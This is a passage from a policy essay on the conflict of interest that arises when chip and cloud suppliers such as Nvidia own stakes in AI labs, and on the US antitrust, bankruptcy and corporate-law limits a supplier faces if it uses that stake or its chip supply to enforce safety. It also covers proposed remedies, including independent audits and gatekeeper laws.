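Technology suppliers sometimes cut off customers because of their conduct. Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence and that Parler couldn't moderate such content effectively. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid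 mass surveillance of civilians.

Neither supplier is known to have owned any part of its customer, which is consistent with the view that ownership makes suppliers lenient. But both customers brought in a tiny part of the supplier's revenue, and both suppliers acted under intense public criticism. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli ministry. Amazon could drop Parler with little loss of income, whereas a cloud company that dropped OpenAI or Anthropic would lose one of its largest customers even if it owned no shares in either.

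Nearly every comparison has the same problem, because suppliers invest in the labs that buy the most. Large stakes and large sales therefore go together, and either could make a supplier lenient. Nvidia's investment in Anthropic partly separates the two, because Huang's views are on record before and after it. He dismissed Amodei's warnings in June 2025, when Nvidia had no stake in Anthropic, and again in September 2026, when it did, so the stake can't be what first made him sceptical. His interest in selling chips to the whole industry is a better explanation, along with sincere belief. But he was talking about AI in general, and Nvidia might still treat a particular lab's failures more leniently once it owns part of that lab.

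Three cases are also too few to show that suppliers are unwilling to restrict labs. A supplier that would restrict a lab after half of all serious failures would still let three in a row pass one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so even a fairly strict supplier might not have acted after the failures at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The failures weren't equally serious either, and a sensible supplier might have judged that none of them justified withholding chips.

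A better test would compare how one supplier responded to similar misconduct at two labs of similar size, only one of which it partly owned. Nvidia can no longer provide that test among the leading American labs that depend on outside suppliers, because it has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent. AMD might have provided one, since it has sold chips to OpenAI without owning any of it, but it bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026.

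## Legal limits on using a stake, and ways to reduce the conflict

A supplier that uses its shares to make a lab safer takes on legal risks that it could avoid by remaining a passive investor. American law is stricter with investors who try to influence a company than with those who only want a return, and good motives make little difference.

### Notifying the government

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act normally requires anyone buying voting shares worth more than about $134 million to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and to wait 30 days before completing the purchase. It exempts investors who buy solely for investment and will hold no more than 10 percent of the voting shares. The exemption has no dollar limit under the rule reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 802.9*, so even a stake as large as Nvidia's in OpenAI could qualify.

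An investor loses the exemption by intending to take part in the company's "basic business decisions". The FTC (2015) gave the example of the investment firm Third Point. Its funds bought Yahoo shares without notifying anyone while the firm sounded out possible chief executives and drew up its own list of directors. Seeking a board seat, soliciting other shareholders' votes or competing with the company also counts against an investor. JD Supra describes a case in which FTC staff objected to an investor's letter about ways to structure a merger, even though the investor was only considering sending it.

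Third Point paid no fine, but the Justice Department later sought $19 million from ValueAct, an investor in the oil services companies Baker Hughes and Halliburton, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. ValueAct settled for $11 million.

A supplier that plans to press a lab on safety can avoid this risk by notifying the government, which costs a chipmaker very little. Nvidia did so for its stake in Intel, even though the stake was only about 4 percent, and the FTC cleared the investment in December 2025. Nvidia probably couldn't use the exemption for a lab's voting shares, because it develops AI models that compete with the labs' models. Non-voting shares generally require no notification, so Nvidia's non-voting stake in Anthropic doesn't raise the problem.

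### Influencing competing labs

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, forbids buying shares when doing so may substantially reduce competition, but it exempts passive investors. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC and DOJ Weigh In on the Applicability of Antitrust Laws* (2025) explains that the exemption lasts only while the owner doesn't use the shares to reduce competition, as the Supreme Court said in a 1957 case against the chemical company du Pont.

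Du Pont is a close precedent for Nvidia because it also owned part of a customer. It held 23 percent of General Motors and sold the carmaker paint and fabrics. The Court found that the stake gave du Pont an unfair advantage over other suppliers. Nvidia would risk a similar finding if it used its shares in a lab to keep out AMD's chips.

In a more recent case, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in 2024, alleging that the investment companies had used their shares in competing coal producers to reduce output. The Justice Department and the FTC backed the states' legal arguments in May 2025, and the department quoted the Supreme Court's view that "social justifications" don't make anticompetitive conduct lawful.

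Dulani and Warr (2025), in *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*, report that the agencies accept investors talking to a company about its board, executive pay and public reporting, but not pressing it for specific operational decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether the agencies endorsed the theory that common ownership itself harms competition. An article on Mondaq says they embraced it, while Dulani and Warr think they declined to support it. Dulani and Warr's reading fits better, because the agencies objected to how the investors allegedly used their shares, not to their owning shares.

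Nvidia could therefore ask OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to publish their safety test results with little legal risk. Asking one lab to improve its security would be an operational request, so Nvidia might no longer count as a passive investor, but the government would still have to show that the request harmed competition. Asking all three to train smaller models or release them later would be much riskier, because it would resemble the alleged coal scheme.

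Safety would be a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that whether competition is harmful is a question for Congress.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, and the Justice Department holds that a company can't avoid this by sending a different representative to each board. Nvidia therefore couldn't safely place nominees on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. An Nvidia executive could perhaps join one lab's board, because the ban doesn't apply when the competing sales are less than 2 percent of either company's total sales, and Nvidia earns little directly from its own AI models.

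### Choosing which labs get chips

An American company acting alone can generally choose its customers, but a dominant company has less freedom if its choices protect or extend its market power. If Nvidia cut off a lab over poor security but kept supplying a partly owned lab with the same weakness, the excluded lab could argue in court that security was a pretext. European law is stricter because it forbids a dominant company from putting some trading partners at a disadvantage by treating equivalent deals differently. In both the US and Europe, Nvidia's best defence would be a written standard it applied to every customer.

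*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department inquiry, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it has pressured buyers. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia arranged its deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying the company.

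Officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This bears directly on safety conditions, because offering more chips to labs that pass a security audit would use the same power for a different purpose. Nvidia's lawyers might advise against such an offer while the inquiry is open. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, as 鲍 points out, and this one may never lead to a lawsuit.

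Stan notes that Nvidia also faces an antitrust investigation in France. Neither the European Commission nor Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is known to have opened a case about Nvidia's stakes in labs. The British authority can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which can come from contracts as well as shares. It decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It might decide differently if a supplier obtained a veto over a lab's releases.

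### When a lender becomes an insider

Lucent had to give back $188.2 million that Winstar had repaid because the courts treated Lucent as an insider, and a chipmaker that lends to a lab could face the same claim. American bankruptcy law lists some insiders, including directors, anyone in control of the company and any company that holds 20 percent of its votes. Judges can add others, as they did with Lucent. In 2018, the Supreme Court left most of this judgment to the bankruptcy judge who hears the evidence, so a lender can't be sure of its status in advance.

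A lender doesn't become an insider just by enforcing its contract. An appeals court ruled that the banks of W. T. Grant, a retailer that failed in the 1970s, had acted within their rights when they watched the company closely and pressed it for more collateral. But in the *American Lumber* case of 1980, a bank had controlled which of a failing company's bills got paid and had favoured those that protected its own collateral, so the court put the bank's claims behind those of other creditors.

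A chipmaker would therefore face fairly little legal risk if it withheld the next instalment of a loan until an auditor confirmed that the lab had met a safety covenant. It would face much more if it chose the lab's head of safety, approved each training run or decided how the lab spent its money. But a chipmaker that cared about safety might want those powers in an emergency.

Suppose a lab repays a $2 billion unsecured loan to its supplier 200 days before going bankrupt. An ordinary lender would normally keep the money, but a supplier that counted as an insider could have to return it and claim alongside the other creditors. If creditors then received 20 cents on the dollar, the supplier would lose $1.6 billion.

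A guarantor can face such a claim without having received any money. If OpenAI paid overdue rent in Ohio in the year before a bankruptcy, the payment would reduce what Nvidia owed on its guarantee. If a court considered Nvidia an insider, the trustee could try to recover the value of that benefit from it. Regular rent paid on time would mostly be safe from recovery. OpenAI also has other suppliers and investors, so Nvidia could more easily show that the two dealt at arm's length than it could with a neocloud like Nscale.

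### What directors may give up for safety

Nvidia, like Anthropic, is a Delaware corporation, and its directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. They can give up sales for safety if they believe this will benefit the company in the long run, for example by preventing an accident that would damage the whole industry. Delaware law would normally protect such a decision if it was informed, even if it turned out badly.

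Nvidia's directors could not openly sacrifice shareholders' money for the public's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two controlling shareholders of the classified advertising site craigslist had adopted a measure that weakened eBay, a minority shareholder, and defended it as a way to preserve the site's culture of public service. The judge ruled that a for-profit corporation can't adopt a policy that aims to forgo shareholder profit. Nvidia's board could therefore lawfully turn away a careless lab to protect future chip sales, but not purely out of concern for humanity. In practice, a board with both motives could easily cite future sales as its reason.

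Delaware law probably doesn't require Nvidia to act, though. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most serious legal and safety risks. In 2019, the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before contaminated products killed three people. But Blue Bell made the ice cream itself, whereas Nvidia makes the chips that labs use to train their own models.

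Anthropic's directors have more freedom than those of an ordinary corporation, because a public benefit corporation doesn't have to put shareholders' profits first. They could accept a supplier's request to delay a model even if shareholders never recovered the cost. If the request reduced chip sales, the supplier's directors would still need a business reason for making it.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

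A supplier is reluctant to restrict a lab partly because of its shares in the lab and its guarantees, and partly because of its sales. Economists have proposed capping the stakes that large investment companies can hold. The other remedies here are possibilities borrowed from other industries.

Fuller disclosure would let outsiders see the conflict. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) describes side terms attached to some of Nvidia's investments, such as capacity reservations at CoreWeave and a commitment by Nebius to deploy five gigawatts. It also reports that investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission are starting to ask whether disclosure is keeping up with these deals. A supplier could also state whether any of its funding depends on a lab's safety conduct, which would reveal little of commercial value.

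But disclosure doesn't change the supplier's incentives, and it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

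Nvidia could also separate the staff who manage its investments from those who allocate chips. In 2003, regulators ordered Wall Street banks to make a similar change by keeping stock analysts apart from the bankers who sought business from the companies the analysts covered. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that analysts had stopped favouring their banks' clients with optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones about them. A chipmaker's staff might likewise stop giving an affiliated lab extra chips but still hesitate to cut it off.

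Separation also doesn't resolve the conflict for executives who oversee both groups, as Kress does because she is both Nvidia's interim chief executive and its finance chief. A strict barrier would also stop investment staff from passing on what they learned about a lab's security, so it would need an exception for safety warnings.

A committee of independent directors could make these decisions instead. The White House Accord already calls for a board committee to oversee each signatory's own models, and Nvidia could give its committee authority over sales to dangerous customers. This would take the decisions away from executives whose pay depends on sales or the share price. But the committee would still owe duties to Nvidia's shareholders, so it would have to consider the lost sales and the fall in the value of Nvidia's stakes. It would also need its own technical advisers and the power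 to act without the chief executive's approval.

Placing the shares with an independent trustee would remove the supplier's votes but not its financial interest. A trial judge tried something similar with du Pont, letting it keep its General Motors shares but passing most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1961 and ordered du Pont to dispose of the shares, partly because the two companies would still have shared interests. At Anthropic, where suppliers have almost no votes, a trustee would change little unless it also had instructions to sell.

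A cap on stakes reduces a supplier's financial interest in not restricting a lab. In the earlier example, a supplier with 4 percent of a lab lost $3.4 billion by restricting it when another customer was waiting for the chips. With a 1 percent stake, it would lose about $1.2 billion, made up of $0.75 billion on the shares and $0.42 billion on the guarantee. The labs would bear much of the cost of a cap, because they would have to raise the missing money elsewhere.

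Depending on its design, a cap on shareholdings could give a chipmaker a stronger reason to favour one AI lab. Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl (2017) proposed that large investors in a concentrated industry should hold either no more than 1 percent of the industry or shares in only one of its companies. Nvidia could satisfy the second option by selling its shares in Anthropic and SpaceX and keeping those in OpenAI, but it would then have more reason to favour OpenAI over the others.

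Equal safety terms for every buyer deal with favouritism better than a cap does. A supplier could require the same security audit from any lab that ordered computing above a set amount, whether or not the supplier owned shares in the lab, and require cloud companies to pass the condition on to their customers. The threshold would spare small customers, since a $5 million audit would add 0.05 percent to a $10 billion order but 10 percent to a $50 million one. American law has long placed a similar duty on cable companies that own television channels, barring them from unfairly denying those channels to competing distributors.

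A supplier that applies the same terms to every lab could still make them lenient enough for every lab to meet, because it earns money from all of them. Nvidia and AMD could prevent labs from shopping around by adopting the same terms, but an agreement between competitors about whom to supply would carry a serious antitrust risk without government backing.

### Replacing the supplier's judgment with an audit

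An outside audit can spare a supplier from making a difficult safety judgment itself, since it only has to check the audit's result. An Illinois law will be the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A supplier could use these audits in its contracts, for example by withholding new financing from a lab that left a serious finding uncorrected for 60 days. This would also help the supplier in court, because it would be applying a public standard rather than directing the lab's business.

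A yearly audit would miss many problems at labs that release several models a year. If auditors only checked whether a lab followed its own rules, a lab with weak rules could pass. Someone would also have to decide how to respond to a bad result, and the supplier's financial interest would matter in that decision unless the contract set the consequences in advance.

How auditors are paid also affects what they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team check their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.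 AI suppliers could pay into a similar fund without choosing the auditors.

### The case against supplier enforcement

Many of these remedies would be unnecessary if governments enforced safety and suppliers did no more than obey the law. A regulator can demand evidence, must give reasons and has to defend its decision in court. By contrast, a lab that loses its chips because of a supplier's private judgment may have no appeal, and the supplier may know little about AI safety. Nvidia also owns shares in competing labs, sells its own models and wants labs to avoid rival chips, so its motives would look suspect even if it refused to supply a lab out of real concern for safety.

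This is a strong argument against letting Nvidia decide case by case which labs are safe enough. It is a weaker argument against all private action, because the United States has no binding federal safety standard for the most capable models. Governments can also misuse their power. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to punish the lab for limiting dangerous uses of its models, and suppliers helped to protect it.

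The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in *Gatekeepers* (1986) that enlisting third parties to prevent wrongdoing makes sense when ordinary penalties don't deter it, the third parties don't have enough reason to act on their own, and the law can make them act at a reasonable cost. Banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions even when the customer is profitable. A law could similarly require chip and cloud companies to stop new deliveries to a lab once a regulator found a serious violation. The regulator would judge safety, and a supplier that ignored the order to protect its investment would face penalties.

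Such a law would still leave suppliers some discretion in emergencies. If a cloud company discovered that thieves were copying a lab's model weights, a regulator's ruling could come too late. The company could suspend the affected systems for a few days and inform the authorities, who would decide whether to continue the suspension.
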